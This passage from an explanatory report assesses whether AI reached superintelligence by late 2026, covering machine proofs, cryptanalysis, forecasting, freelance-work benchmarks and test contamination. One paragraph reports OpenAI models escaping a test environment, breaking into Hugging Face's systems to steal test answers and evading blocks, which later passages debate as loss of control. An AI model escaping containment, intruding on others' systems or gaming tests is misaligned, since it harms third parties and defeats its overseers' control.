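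The best-known remaining problem is P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), Fortnow writes that nobody should expect AI to settle it soon, and he thinks it needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own. Scott Aaronson is more hopeful. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that after the November results he felt for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ might not be far off. Fortnow's forecast calls for caution because he has underestimated AI before. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his published proofs, and he now says he failed to imagine that it would find the proofs itself within five years.

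Besides proving theorems, mathematicians build theories that explain why a statement is true, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that nobody yet knows whether AI can do this. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis mostly combined ideas that people had already experimented with. The full proof seemed to him to use "completely different ingredients". Kevin Buzzard, who helped check the full proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct but "don't know what the proof is". It may take months or years to find out what its ingredients are.

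The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that Alpöge's 17 million lines aren't really a proof, because people have to be able to share and understand a proof. This is a dispute about the word "proof", since the lines still settle whether the hypothesis is true, which generations of mathematicians had failed to do. But the philosophers are right that AI is still bad at explaining its proofs, and a mathematician who couldn't explain a proof to colleagues would be worse at the job than one who could.

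### Codes and forecasts

HAWK, a method of signing digital messages designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard. It had survived two years of attempts by experts to break it, which is how cryptographers test new codes. In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved its key strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that this took 60 hours and that running the model cost about $100,000.

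Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a key from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 quintillion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack did no harm, but it is good evidence of ability because specialists had been looking for this kind of weakness.

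Results on RSA, an older and widely used code, are more mixed. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, reports that an engineer at Anthropic used Claude to break RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, in September. Claude adapted decades-old software to run on up to 2,048 graphics processors for ten days, which saved a great deal of engineering work but involved no new mathematics. In November, Google DeepMind's agents and a group of academic cryptographers found two more efficient ways to attack 1,024-bit RSA keys, which modern banking no longer relies on.

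Forecasters, unlike mathematicians, cannot prove their answers. They weigh incomplete evidence about subjects such as politics and business, then wait to see who was right. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Agence France-Presse reported that no AI had won it before.

One contest can depend on luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more careful comparison, on questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a margin too small to count as a win. The gap had been just as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. The bots have caught up with professionals quickly but have not yet clearly outperformed them.

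### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to a whole job. It uses projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Human judges then compare the two pieces of work, and the score is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

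In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Many of the agents' failures were basic. They delivered files that would not open, left out parts of the job, or produced work that no client would accept from a professional. Some work was inconsistent, such as drawings of a house that looked different from one view to the next. An agent can do each step of a project fairly well and still fail in this way if it doesn't check the result as a client would.

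Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent. This is a large rise, but the best system still did worse than the freelancer on nearly three projects in five.

Some freelancers do worse work than others, so a second human freelancer would not score 100 per cent either, and AI could match people at a lower score. The comparison is with one competent professional, not the best in the field, so a system could score 100 per cent and still fall well short of superintelligence. The index also leaves out jobs that involve teamwork or going back and forth with a client, where social skill counts for more.

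The research organisation METR compares machines with people by the length of the tasks they can finish. It estimates how long a human expert would need for tasks that an AI agent has an even chance of completing. According to Shivam, this rose from about four minutes for a leading model in March 2024 to about twelve hours by early 2026, a 180-fold increase. Agents still fail half the time on tasks of that length, a rate few employers would tolerate in a person.

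All of this work happens on a computer. Most definitions of superintelligence cover only cognitive work, so a machine could qualify without being able to lift a box or thread a needle. Genewein and colleagues also leave progress in robotics out of their forecasts. But some cognitive skill is hard to separate from a body. A nurse who walks into an unfamiliar house has to judge quickly what matters there, and proving a theorem or completing a freelance project doesn't test that. The best evidence of superhuman ability comes from mathematics and code, so it is a poor guide to this kind of judgement.

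There is better evidence about how AI copes with unfamiliar computer systems. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. Shivam reports that they took about 17,600 actions over several days and changed tactics whenever something blocked them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can cope only with situations its makers have prepared it for.

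### How far to trust the scores

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high test scores are poor evidence of general ability. One reason is contamination, where a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then do well by remembering them. In some multiple-choice tests, researchers hid one of the wrong options and found that commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the test. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable.

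Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which the best systems scored about 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

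Contamination raises a model's score, while tests that reject correct answers lower it. The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which it had picked because a model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the whole set. The score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model that scored 80 per cent was close to the highest score possible without having seen the answers, or had remembered many of them.

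Leading systems at first scored only about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test using private code that models were unlikely to have seen. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the drop. They add that companies have gamed leaderboards based on users' votes by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

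These are good reasons to distrust the scores in a company's announcement, but they do not apply to a machine-checked proof of an open problem. Nobody had a proof of VP ≠ VNP, so no training data could contain one. A program checked the proof, so confident writing could not have helped it pass. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker is a small, strictly logical program that works quite differently from a language model, and that programmers have written several versions in different programming languages. A mistake in one version is unlikely to be present in the others.

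A checker can't determine whether a theorem is the one people wanted proved. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, concerned a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians disagree about whether the proof answers the original question, although the logic is flawless. This doubt doesn't arise for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement was in the public library before anyone proved it.

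Forecasting contests are also hard to contaminate, since nobody knows the answers when the models make their predictions. The Remote Labor Index is easier to doubt, because it relies on human judges and on projects that people have already completed. But the jump from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent is large, and the usual kind of contamination would require a model to produce a finished design or film from memory.

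### Has the singularity arrived?

Between May and July 2026, several heads of technology companies said or suggested that the singularity had begun. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was the most careful, saying on 20 May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity" and describing current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. On 22 July Elon Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity". Three days later a podcast released an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said much the same. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "we're now actually in the moment" that people used to joke about over lunch.

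In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined "singularity", and considered several meanings. If it means technology that people can't control, Marcus argued, people can still switch AI off, and the attack on Hugging Face began with a test that people at OpenAI had launched without the normal safeguards. If it means people merging with machines, as Kurzweil hopes, that hasn't happened. If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, Marcus thought it laughable to claim that one exists.

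To support this, Marcus returned to ten tasks from an earlier bet about what AI could do. They include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. In July, Marcus counted at most two of the ten that AI could do. The list is a fair test of breadth, but the count was soon out of date. Another task was to turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. By September, Claude had done this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a project for which Buzzard had planned five years.

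Most of the other replies were also about what the word means. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed, since Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Bostrom told Business Insider that the singularity might be like falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the point of no return without noticing. He saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, but thought that the lack of continual learning still held AI back. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney quoted by The Week, rejected any such comparison between people and machines, arguing that the two are not progressing along a single scale.

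The table separates the main meanings and gives the position in December 2026.

| What "singularity" means | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| Technical progress too fast for people to follow | In parts of mathematics, yes; in most fields, no |
| AI that improves itself without people directing the work | No. AI does much of the labour, but people still choose most of the aims |
| A system far beyond the best people in virtually all cognitive domains | No |
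| A future too strange for anyone to foresee | Partly. Forecasters did badly on mathematics in 2026, but much else was predictable |
| People merging with machines | No |

Altman and Russell seem to agree about nearly all the facts. In his 2025 essay on the subject, Altman described only a "larval version" of self-improvement, which he distinguished from an AI that updates its own code without help. They mostly disagree about whether an early stage of the process deserves the name. James Barrat, a writer on the dangers of AI, has a more factual dispute with Marcus. Barrat agreed with Altman because he thought the Hugging Face attack showed that AI had already "slipped from our control", whereas Marcus thinks a physical barrier would have prevented it. Finding out how well such barriers work could settle that dispute.

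The November results revived the claim. Bauschard argues that AI is now producing new knowledge and that some of it helps to build better AI, which is the loop Good described. One of Bauschard's examples is a new method for multiplying large tables of numbers, the main calculation in running a neural network. When the tables double in width, the work grows about 4.8-fold with OpenAI's method, compared with about 5.2-fold for the previous record. The saving is large in theory, but realizing it depends on finding an efficient way to run the method on real hardware, and Root.cz notes that nobody knows yet whether engineers can. Bauschard's claim that AI produces new knowledge is much better supported than the claim that this knowledge helps to build better AI.

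### What this does to the objections

Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This worry is reasonable, because computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it much easier to train models on them. The Metaculus results and the Remote Labor Index are therefore better evidence about performance "across domains" than the Riemann proof, though less impressive. Neither a forecast nor a building design comes with an automatic check, and machines improved rapidly at both in about a year.

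Some of the old objections no longer hold in 2026. Lovelace's claim that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do is false, since nobody knew how to refute the assumption about 3-SAT or prove VP ≠ VNP. The same results refute the idea that AI can only repeat what is in its training data. Critics can still say that it recombines existing ideas, as most human mathematicians do. Kelly's suggestion that human intelligence might already be at the maximum also looks untenable in mathematics. Keating thought that people had perhaps lacked the "mental capacity" to combine the ideas in OpenAI's proof of the weaker Riemann result.

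Other objections have weakened but have not been refuted. Hoel and LeCun's group expect specialists to beat generalists, yet versions of Claude now do research mathematics, break codes and complete design projects. A specialised program might still beat Claude at any one of these, and the results come from different versions, some of which Anthropic has not released. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as brains and machines work differently. The remaining failures on freelance projects fit that view for now, but if scores on those projects keep rising as they have, such advantages will be hard to find in work people do on a computer.

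The record has little bearing on a third group of questions. A system can prove theorems in a single long session without learning on the job, so these results don't answer the objection about continual learning. There is little evidence either way about teaching, negotiating or managing people, all of which fall under Bostrom's definition. The results also don't affect the arguments of Searle and Jefferson, which concern understanding and feeling rather than performance.

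The DeepMind standard, which requires a machine to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts, is also far off in most fields. On the Riemann hypothesis alone, Alpöge and Claude arguably did something comparable, solving in six weeks a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. But they started with everything those mathematicians had learned, and Alpöge is human. Mathematicians will have to read the proof to learn whether Claude invented new concepts along the way.
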